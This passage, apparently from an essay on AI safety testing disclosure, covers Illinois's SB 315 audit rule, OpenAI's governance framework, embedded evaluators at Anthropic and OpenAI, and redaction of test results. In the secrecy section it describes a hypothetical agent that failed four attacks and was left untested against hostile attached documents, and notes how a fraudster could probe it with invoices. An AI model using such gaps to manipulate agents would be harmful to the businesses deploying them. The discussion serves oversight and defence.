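Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, uses much the same definitions and thresholds as California's and New York's laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But it goes further by requiring large developers, from 1 January 2028, to hire a third party each year for what the law calls "an independent audit of compliance" with its section on safety frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026)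 finds no equivalent requirement in either of the other states. It lists SB 315's maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

According to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft, the auditor must also have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days. These rules should make it harder for a developer to hide a broken promise, but whether they expose a gap in testing depends largely on what the developer promised. If a framework commits a company to testing four kinds of attack and the company tests all four, an auditor can find full compliance while how the system handles a fifth kind remains unknown. The auditor could still recommend testing the fifth, but a finding of compliance wouldn't mean that the tests were broad enough.

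The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to follow it. OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold", which are similar to the expiry row in System A's report. It will update its report on a model if it has good reason to think that this justification has been seriously undermined, for example by further training, a new use or a serious incident. It will also consider every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models.

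The six-month check has exceptions, including one for models whose capabilities haven't materially changed. But attackers can find better ways to attack an unchanged model. A new method of attack should trigger an update under the general rule, though OpenAI doesn't list it among its examples.

The same document shows how a legal framework can add a risk to a coverage table without supplying a test for it. It covers harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own safety framework in 2025. OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess this risk, and expects monitoring after release to be more useful than testing beforehand. For now, the honest entry would be "no established test", which is more informative than leaving out the row.

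### Assessors inside the companies

Someone who works inside a company can see which tests it didn't run. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as its own employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

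OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These arrangements could fill gaps in the laws, since an assessor can report that nobody tested a serious kind of attack. How much the public learns will depend on the redactions and the agreed scope. If an assessor may examine only cyberattacks, readers can't infer anything about biological weapons from its silence, so its report should list what it wasn't asked to examine. Delays also matter, because a warning that arrives after a launch can't inform the decision to launch.

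Bank examiners are also backed by a regulator. METR's staff can publish a criticism, but neither company has announced that METR can stop a release. Having METR in both companies should make comparisons easier, though anything METR tends to overlook could go unnoticed in both.

### Secrecy and length

Developers can fairly object that publishing all this detail can help attackers. The text of the four successful attacks on System A can be left out of the public report and put in a restricted annex for the insurer, its auditor and anyone else who has agreed to keep it secret. SB 53 already works somewhat like this. Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

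The line "Attached documents: untested" is harder to handle because it shows a fraudster where to start. If the insurer can't close the gap before launch, it could name the class only in the annex and state publicly that one of five classes is untested. But hiding the name would delay a fraudster only briefly, since they can send a few invoices and see whether the agent mishandles them. It could also keep the gap from honest buyers, who would have no reason to look for it.

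Long reports also go unread. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 ran to 153 pages, and VentureBeat observes that companies can struggle to make sense of such documents. If every category of harm needs Kaur's 22 fields, a model tested on ten categories will have 220 entries. Specialists need these details to check the work, but the manager who signs the release will probably read one line. For System A, it could be:

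*Between 1.6% and 21.6% overall, before sampling error: 4 failures in 200 scenarios, one try each, with attached documents untested.*

A salesperson can still cut everything after the colon, but people who hear "between 1.6% and 21.6%" are likely to ask why the range is so wide. If they heard only "2%", they wouldn't know there was a range to ask about.
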